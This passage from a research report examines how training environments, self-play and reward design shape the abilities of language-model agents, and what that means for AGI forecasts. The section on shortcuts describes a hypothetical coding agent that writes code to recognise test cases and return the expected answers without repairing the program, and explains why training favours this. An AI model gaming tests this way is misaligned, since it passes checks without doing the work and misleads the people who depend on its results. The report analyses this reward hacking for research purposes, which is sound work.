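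Stratagem's result is also harder to attribute to the game alone, because GPT-4 graded the reasoning and had learned from human text which kinds of reasoning people consider general. If Stratagem's advantage is real, it comes partly from GPT-4's assessment of what will transfer, which the game doesn't provide.

### Games written by a language model

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to invent new games, since researchers can write only so many by hand. The model filled in templates that fixed how the reward worked, so it couldn't write a game with a faulty scoring system. A second model then wrote its own version from the same rules, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions ever produced different outcomes. This process added 26 games to versions of SPIRAL's three, with 336 variants that changed the rules, the size of the game or how the text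 described it.

Qwen3-4B-Base first learned to imitate a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as that model played the games against itself. It then improved through its own self-play. Li and colleagues also trained it on the same amount of material from two other sources.

| Training | Average on 13 benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| None | 45.5% |
| Imitation on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6% |
| Imitation on reasoning problems that aren't games | 60.8% |
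| Imitation on the full collection of games | 62.5% |
| Imitation on the full collection, then self-play | 64.9% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model. Training on its solutions to ordinary reasoning problems raised the average by 15.3 points, and replacing these problems with the full collection of games added another 1.7. Self-play, the only stage in which the model learned from rewards, added 2.4. Li and colleagues report that transfer grows with the number of game families, which is consistent with RLVE. But going from three games to the full collection added only 1.9 points, far less than imitating the larger model did.

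### Whether the ability was already there

All these gains could instead come from *elicitation*, where training brings out abilities the model already had. That would explain why base models gain so much from SPIRAL and models with more training gain so little.

SPIRAL's results on other games support this explanation. Liu, Yu and colleagues measured how often several models beat Gemini 2.0 Flash at six games, three of which were new to the models they had trained. The base model won 18.7% of its games, and the model trained on three games won 59.5%. But a model with ordinary instruction training and no self-play on these games won 57.6%. In Pig Dice, the base model won 0.2% of the time, while a model trained only on noughts and crosses won 97.6%. Noughts and crosses is unlikely to have taught the model the odds of rolling dice, so it more plausibly learned to answer with valid moves and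 could then use what it already knew.

Researchers can test for elicitation by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 60% of the time and the second never. With one attempt per problem, training has raised the average success rate from 2% to 30%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first. Training has made the model more reliable on one problem but hasn't enabled it to solve any problem the base model couldn't.

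*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) applied this test to the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a system in which a model sets itself programming problems and learns to solve them. The problems grew harder during training, as in an autocurriculum. In versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the trained models did better than the base models with few attempts and worse with many. The base models' advantage was not statistically significant, so the result is stronger evidence that self-play added no new solutions than that it removed old ones.

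One weakness of the test is that a model can succeed after many attempts without being able to solve the problem. For example, one of the benchmarks was AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem about 23% of the time.

Chae and colleagues also argue, on theoretical grounds, that self-play can't produce solutions to which the base model assigns zero probability. But a language model assigns some probability to almost every possible text, so this limit matters mainly when a solution is too unlikely to appear during training. Practice on easier problems can make such solutions more likely. Suppose a solution has five steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will get all five right about once in 100,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems makes each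 step 90% reliable, the model will succeed 59% of the time. The test would still count this as elicitation, because the base model could have found the same solution with enough attempts, even though the trained model can now do something that the base model almost never did.

Another way to test for elicitation is to train with rewards that carry no useful information. If scores still rise, training must be bringing out habits the model already had. Liu, Yu and colleagues came close to this test when they trained a model against an opponent that moved at random. The model's wins depended partly on luck, and training collapsed instead of improving its reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that any reward would have worked. But better moves still win more often against a random opponent, so the reward still carried some information. Deciding each winner by a coin toss would be a cleaner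 test.

Elicitation seems likely to explain much of what base models gained from games. It is a less obvious explanation for RLVE's 3.37-point gain, because that model had already had thousands of hours of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Giving the model many attempts at each problem would help to show whether it had learned anything from the new environments or only become more reliable. All the models in these comparisons had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the balance between elicitation and learning could be different for much larger ones.

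### Software agents as niche constructors

Language-model agents that write software change their environment more than most of the agents described so far. They edit code that other programs depend on, add tests and write tools that they can use later. Careless shortcuts in the code can make their own later changes harder, and keeping it tidy makes them easier. These agents could therefore be described as niche constructors.

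The comparison with niche construction is only partly right, because organisms that modify their environments also change the selection on themselves and their descendants. When a deployed agent edits a company's code, the change lasts, but the agent's weights usually stay the same. During training the weights change, but the attempts that a typical update compares must start from the same state, so the environment discards each attempt's edits before the next one. The agent can therefore change its surroundings during an attempt without changing the selection on later versions of itself.

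If developers train the next model on code that an earlier one wrote, or in environments built with its tools, the earlier model's work affects which abilities the next one needs. Culture had a similar effect on humans, although with models the developers decide what to pass on.

Even if the analogy were exact, it wouldn't show that reshaping makes agents more capable, because tools can remove the need for an ability, as a visible path on the floor did for the small navigating agents. Zeng and colleagues prevented this in RLVE. A model that could run code would have sorted the numbers with a short program, so they made it work out the answer itself because they wanted it to practise reasoning.

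The transfer studies give only a rough indication of whether reshaping matters. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, agents make or move things in TextCraft and AlfWorld but mainly look things up in WebShop and SearchQA. Averaged over both models, training in the first pair raised scores in unfamiliar environments by 3.5 points, and training in the second pair raised them by 5.4. Liu, Guan and colleagues' results also showed no clear pattern. Agents move objects in both SciWorld and ALFWorld, yet training in SciWorld harmed performance in other environments the least and training in ALFWorld harmed it the most. These environments differ in many other ways, so the results can't rule out a benefit from reshaping, but they show no sign of a large one.

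A better experiment would give two copies of a coding model the same long series of tasks, but let only one keep the tools it wrote for use in later tasks. The researchers would then test both copies in an unfamiliar codebase without those tools. If the copy that kept its tools did better only while it had them, the improvement would have been in its surroundings, not in the model itself. If it still did better without them, building on its own work would have taught it something that carried over.

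## Whether training would find a general solution, and what that means for forecasts

Language-model agents start with abilities learned from human text, but an agent that starts with random weights has to reach any general ability through small improvements. Researchers disagree about how many environments would allow this. The answer affects forecasts of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. If suitable environments are rare, computers could become fast enough for AGI long before anyone finds an environment that produces it.

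### The loss landscape

Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, describes the problem using a *loss landscape*. A network's loss is a number that training is meant to reduce, such as the share of tasks it fails. Each possible setting of the weights is a point on a map, and the loss is the height of the ground there. Gradient descent moves downhill in small steps, so it can get stuck in a *local minimum*, where every small step leads upwards even though there is lower ground elsewhere.

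Payoff is how much lower the loss is for general solutions than for narrow ones, and reachability is whether training can get to the general solutions by steadily reducing the loss. In the earlier capacity example, the policy with 100 narrow skills fails 90% of its tasks and the general policy fails 50%. But training never gets from one to the other, because the policies in between fail 95%.

The easy paths hypothesis holds that in many environments, general agents greatly outperform narrow ones and favourable slopes lead to the general ones. The hard paths hypothesis holds that such environments are rare, even among complex collections of many tasks. It can be true even if a general agent would be the best solution in most environments, because training may not find that solution. Gradient descent follows the steepest slope, so it may take a steep route to narrow skills over a gentler one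 to general ability, even if no ridge blocks the gentler route.

Both hypotheses also depend on how training works. A perfect optimiser would go straight to the lowest point, however hilly the landscape. Ngo assumes training methods similar to today's and networks with no strong built-in preference for particular solutions. A better training method could turn a hard-path environment into an easy-path one.

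### Chess, Go and StarCraft

Ngo's main evidence for hard paths is the history of AI. Many people expected machines to need general intelligence to play chess well. Programs then mastered chess, Go and StarCraft but could do little else. Ngo explains that networks are very good at learning exactly what they get feedback on, and large ones can even memorise random answers. He thinks anyone who claims to know which tasks require general intelligence should explain why their judgement is better than that of earlier researchers who made similar claims about other tasks.

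These games are evidence that people overestimate how much ability a task demands. They are weaker evidence about whether training can find a general solution, because a general mind may have no advantage at chess over a specialised program of the same size. If so, there was no better general solution for training to find.

Ngo discounts the obvious counterexample, human evolution, because of the observer-selection problem. He suggests that competing agents, realistic simulations or certain kinds of human feedback might create easier paths, but expects some useful features to be hard to build. Even the best video games of the time didn't let players use objects as flexibly as people use tools. Training an AI to invent scientific theories might require thousands or millions of example theories, and people may not have produced enough.

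### One reward in a rich world

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) defend a position close to easy paths. They hypothesise that every ability people associate with intelligence can be explained as a means of earning more reward. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location.

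They apply a version of the argument from limited capacity to a single world. A person might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, become a farmer or a hunter, and live through a war or a plague of locusts. Nobody could be born with detailed knowledge for every possible life, so the environment requires an ability to learn. It also requires generalisation, because an animal keeps encountering new trees, injuries and droughts.

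"Reward is enough" argues that one simple reward in one sufficiently rich environment should be enough to produce general intelligence. On this view, the details of the environment affect which abilities an agent develops, but some form of intelligence should emerge regardless. The reward doesn't need careful design either. An agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects might eventually learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying machines and found a pebble company.

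The pebble example shows that a general solution can have a high payoff. Silver and colleagues argue that training can also reach one, because an agent that can keep adjusting its behaviour to increase its reward must eventually develop any ability its environment repeatedly demands. But an agent in a local minimum can't keep improving through small adjustments, so their argument assumes that the problem Ngo describes doesn't arise. Silver and colleagues also don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. They present the claim that powerful learning agents will become intelligent in practice as a conjecture.

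Their evidence includes AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from wins and losses alone and developed skill at openings, local battles and protecting a lead. The same method produced different abilities when applied to chess. Ngo could accept all of this, because the program learned each game separately and each time became an expert at one game.

The published replies mostly dispute other parts of the hypothesis. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that the paper repeats its thesis instead of offering specific evidence. Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that maximising reward does not explain many of the abilities in question, including language, social intelligence and generalisation.

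*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against using a single number as the reward. A hypothetical delivery robot that gains 1 point per parcel and loses 100 points for injuring someone would accept an injury in exchange for 101 parcels. A system that tracked safety separately could refuse that trade. This is a serious objection to using one number to represent what people want, but it has less bearing on whether a rich environment would make an agent generally capable, because a dangerous robot could still be very capable.

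### Letting an algorithm build the environments

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, agrees with Ngo that fixed games aren't enough. However much an agent plays Go or virtual football against itself, it won't learn to write poetry or invent flying machines, because everything in its world except the players stays the same. Clune proposes *AI-generating algorithms*, which would learn how to produce general AI by searching for network designs, better learning methods and training environments. He considers the search for environments the least understood part and probably the hardest.

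One approach would be to define intelligence and reward environments for producing more of it. Clune compares this to breeding bacteria for high IQ scores. Every bacterium would score zero, so breeders couldn't tell which ones to keep. A score can also favor the wrong steps. Microwave ovens came from radar research, and engineers paid only to heat food faster would probably never have worked on radar.

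Clune therefore prefers algorithms that keep producing varied challenges and agents that can meet them. An early example is POET, which trains simulated robots to cross obstacle courses. It starts with one easy course and one robot. When the robot does well enough, POET makes a slightly altered copy of the course and trains a copy of the best current robot on it. The first robot continues to practise on the original course. POET discards a new course if it is too easy or if it is too hard for all the current robots.

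POET also moves robots between courses. Clune reports that a robot was often stuck in a local optimum on its own course until one from another course replaced it and went on to do much better. A skill that leads to no further progress on one course can improve performance on another, so moving robots gives training more ways to escape local optima. This is direct evidence that varying environments can help training reach better solutions, although the courses contained only hills, gaps and tree stumps, and the robots only learned to cross them.

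Clune supports the larger claim by citing evolution as proof that a simple algorithm can produce general intelligence. Evolution shows that this is possible but, because of the observer-selection problem, not that it is likely. He argues that easy-path environments may be too hard for people to design but not too hard for an algorithm to find. He thought this approach was more likely than hand-building to produce general AI first, though he was highly uncertain.

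### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, return to the question after the success of language models. They concede that agents trained in simulators didn't progress from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended real-world problems, and that human text gave language models much more breadth. But Silver and Sutton argue that imitation alone can't take AI far beyond what people already know, and that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong model.

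They want agents to learn from experience that has four features:

- It continues for months or years instead of ending after a short conversation.
- The agent acts and observes through many channels, such as software and laboratory equipment, as well as through dialogue.
- Rewards come from measured results, such as exam scores or the strength of a material, and not from an expert's opinion of a plan.
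- The agent plans by predicting what its actions will do to the world, and may develop ways of thinking that people don't use.

Long streams of experience would also make an agent's lasting changes to its environment more important. If a coding agent worked on one system for a year and kept learning from the results, a careless change in January could lower its reward in June. Most current training resets the environment too soon for that to happen.

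Their claim about environments is narrower than the one in *Reward is enough*. They cite the argument that one reward may be sufficient, but they propose rewards that combine several measurements according to what the user wants. They also say that the supply of experience must improve as the agent does, because a stronger agent will outgrow any fixed method of generating data.

AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems in a formal language, shows that experience can take a system a long way beyond its human examples. It started with about 100,000 human proofs, generated 100 million more through practice, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But it still needed the human proofs to begin with, and mathematics is unusual in that a computer can check every formal proof quickly and reliably.

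*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a 2026 response, agrees that agents should learn through continuing experience, because fixed datasets only describe the past. Investors have also shown interest in the idea. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reportedly worth about a billion dollars. He therefore has a larger financial interest in the idea than he did when he argued for it as a DeepMind employee.

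### The debate over Ngo's post

Readers raised several objections to Ngo's post. One commenter denied that environments were holding the field back. The commenter argued that a lack of good simulators had not limited progress on Go, and that adding more games seemed pointless when researchers still hadn't produced a single agent that could play all 57 games in a standard Atari collection. The commenter added that even GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had introduced earlier that year, had not gone through all its training text once.

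Ngo replied that useful environments can be scarce even while existing ones remain unsolved, because the question is whether different environments would bring AGI closer. He asked readers to imagine that researchers suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms ten years ahead of their own. If they still wouldn't know what to train on, environments would become the bottleneck. He admitted that the case was much weaker for 2020 and said his main concern was the coming decades.

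Another commenter pointed out that a network trained on human text avoids the chicken-and-egg problem human ancestors faced with language. Technology posed a similar problem, because people need certain abilities before they can build the technological society that rewards those abilities. Ngo agreed and added the point to his post.

They disagreed more about architecture, the way a network is built. The commenter thought GPT-3 couldn't reason because it had the wrong architecture, and that a better-designed network might become generally intelligent if trained on the same text. Ngo thought a network's abilities depend mostly on what it is trained to do. If GPT-3 could predict text so well without reasoning, predicting text might not require much reasoning, just as chess had turned out not to require general intelligence. He called this the same type of evidence as the chess result, though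 significantly weaker, and thought training on text alone might stop producing improvements before models learned to reason well.

Ngo conceded that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought. A reviewer of the post said that hard paths had been a central reason for expecting AGI later than many colleagues did, and that GPT-3's generality had led the reviewer to expect it sooner.

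### Shortcuts that training prefers

A *shortcut* is a way of earning reward without the ability the designer wanted. Suppose a coding agent can either repair a program properly or write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. The shortcut passes 90% of the tests. Proper repair passes 20% now but would pass 95% after enough practice. If the agent tries both equally often, it passes 55% on average. The shortcut scores above that average, so training makes it more common. Once the agent uses the shortcut 99 times in 100, it rarely practises proper repair and stops improving at it. The shortcut is a local optimum, because a better policy exists but training has stopped moving towards it.

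If the shortcut passes every test, no other policy can score higher, so it is a global optimum. A better training method would only find it sooner. To get a general solution instead, designers would have to change the tests or the reward.

In SPIRAL, a 2025 self-play experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning when the correction for one player's advantage was removed, and its benchmark scores fell. Game results might not show this problem, because two copies that have both stopped reasoning can still win about half their games each. With the correction in place, the model kept reasoning, so the algorithm mattered as well as the environment. The collapse may have come from unstable updates rather than a stable preference for short answers, but either way, training moved away from the more general behaviour while the reward stayed the same.

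### How the hypotheses change a forecast

Many forecasts of AGI extrapolate computing power and improvements in algorithms. This approach makes most sense if easy paths are common, because developers can then choose almost any rich environment and wait until they can afford enough training. If most paths are hard, extra training in the wrong environment mainly produces a better specialist.

An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose developers can afford full training runs in 20 different environments, and each has the same independent chance of leading to AGI. The table compares their chance of at least one success with 20 runs and with 2,000.

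| Share of environments that lead to AGI | Chance of success with 20 runs | Chance of success with 2,000 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 18% |

If one environment in 10 works, 20 runs are usually enough to find one that does. If only one in 10,000 works, a hundredfold increase in computing power, to 2,000 runs, raises the chance of success to only 18%. Designers could get the same 18% from 20 runs if they learned enough about which features matter to make each environment a hundred times more likely to work. In this example, computing power and better design can therefore substitute for each other.

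Estimates based on evolution need a similar adjustment. Shulman and Bostrom's range was for the computing power needed to repeat evolution's work once within a year. If only one such attempt in 10,000 would succeed, developers would need 10,000 attempts on average, which raises both ends of the range by a factor of 10,000. If affordable computing power grew tenfold every two years, this increase would add eight years to a forecast. The real delay would probably be shorter, since developers can abandon bad runs early and learn from them.

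When the path to a general solution is easy, better algorithms mainly reduce the compute that training needs. When the path is hard, they might also help training escape local minima, as moving robots between courses did in POET. They can't help when a shortcut already earns the highest possible reward.

Even if easy paths are common, agents that learn from the physical world have to wait for results. A drug trial takes time however fast the computer is, and a thousand week-long experiments, each depending on the one before, would take about 19 years. Silver and Sutton suggest that this delay could slow how quickly AI improves itself. The delay would matter much less in software and mathematics, where computers can check most results quickly.

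### What progress since 2020 supports

As of October 2026, language models can write and repair software, operate computers and solve very difficult mathematics problems. A 2020 forecast that training on text would soon stop producing broader abilities would have been too pessimistic. Ngo considered this plausible but didn't predict it with confidence.

This progress is evidence against one conclusion people might draw from hard paths, that finding a productive source of training would take a very long time. It is weaker evidence about whether such sources are common. Ngo's original question covered datasets as well as interactive environments, so human text can count as one easy path, or at least the start of one. But human text is a very unusual dataset, since it contains much of what billions of people have learned, including worked examples of reasoning about almost every subject. Its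 success therefore doesn't show that most other sources would work too.

Easy paths would have more direct support if agents trained without human data developed broad abilities in many different environments. No experiment in this report has produced such agents. Hide-and-seek agents learned to use tools but gained little that carried over to other tasks, and agents that trained from scratch in BuilderBench failed once the construction tasks became complex. We would expect these results on hard paths. However, developers have spent far more on language models than on experiments of this kind, so the agents may have failed partly because they trained too little.

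Much better reasoning also didn't require a completely new architecture. DeepSeek's reasoning model, which Silver and Sutton cite, learned problem-solving strategies through rewards for good results, and it was a transformer, like GPT-3. Its developers changed what the model was trained to do, and also made it larger and more efficient. This fits Ngo's view that training tasks shape abilities. But reinforcement learning may mostly have brought out reasoning that the model had already learned from text, in which case the commenter was right about how much human text could teach.

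Human data and an agent's own experience may also be useful at different stages. AlphaProof's 100,000 human proofs may have brought it close enough to good solutions for practice to work, and it then generated a thousand times as many proofs itself. If this pattern holds elsewhere, forecasters should look for fields where human examples already provide a starting point and an environment can reliably check results. Progress could be fast in those fields, but that wouldn't show that an agent could start from nothing in most environments.

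### Whether environments are a bottleneck now

In 2020 the commenter could argue that researchers had plenty of unsolved environments left. Since then, at least some models have exhausted the problems they train on. In Zeng and colleagues' RLVE study, a model that had stopped improving gained far more from training on new environments than from a longer run on its old problems. A lack of better environments was therefore a bottleneck for that small model, at least on the study's benchmarks. The result doesn't show that this is the main bottleneck for the largest models, or that adding more environments would lead to AGI.

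In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 2,000 publications on reinforcement learning. They argue that increasingly complex environments, along with better methods, have driven the field's progress. They also describe a split between agents that rely on knowledge from language models and agents that generalise within a domain, such as robotics. In their view, agents still adapt too closely to their training environments, and some with superhuman scores fail after small changes.

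A survey of publications can show that environments and agents became more sophisticated together, but not which caused the other. Researchers build harder environments partly because agents have mastered the old ones. Luo and colleagues find that researchers often choose environments because they are popular, so the number of papers that use an environment is a poor measure of how much agents learn from it.

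People in the industry suggest that good environments are scarce, but some of them make or sell environments and would benefit if AI companies bought more. Their more specific requests are more credible. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that a model already solves occasionally. Suitable environments are therefore scarcer than the total number suggests, and a collection that suits one model may be too easy for the next.

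This shortage differs somewhat from the one Ngo described. A company may need thousands of new coding tasks this year to keep improving its model at coding, and could buy them all without getting any closer to an environment that produces general intelligence. Spending on environments is therefore weak evidence about whether the hard paths hypothesis is true. A more informative test would train one model in many new environments of a familiar kind, give an identical model the same amount of training in a few environments of very different kinds, and compare both on tasks unlike those in either set of environments.
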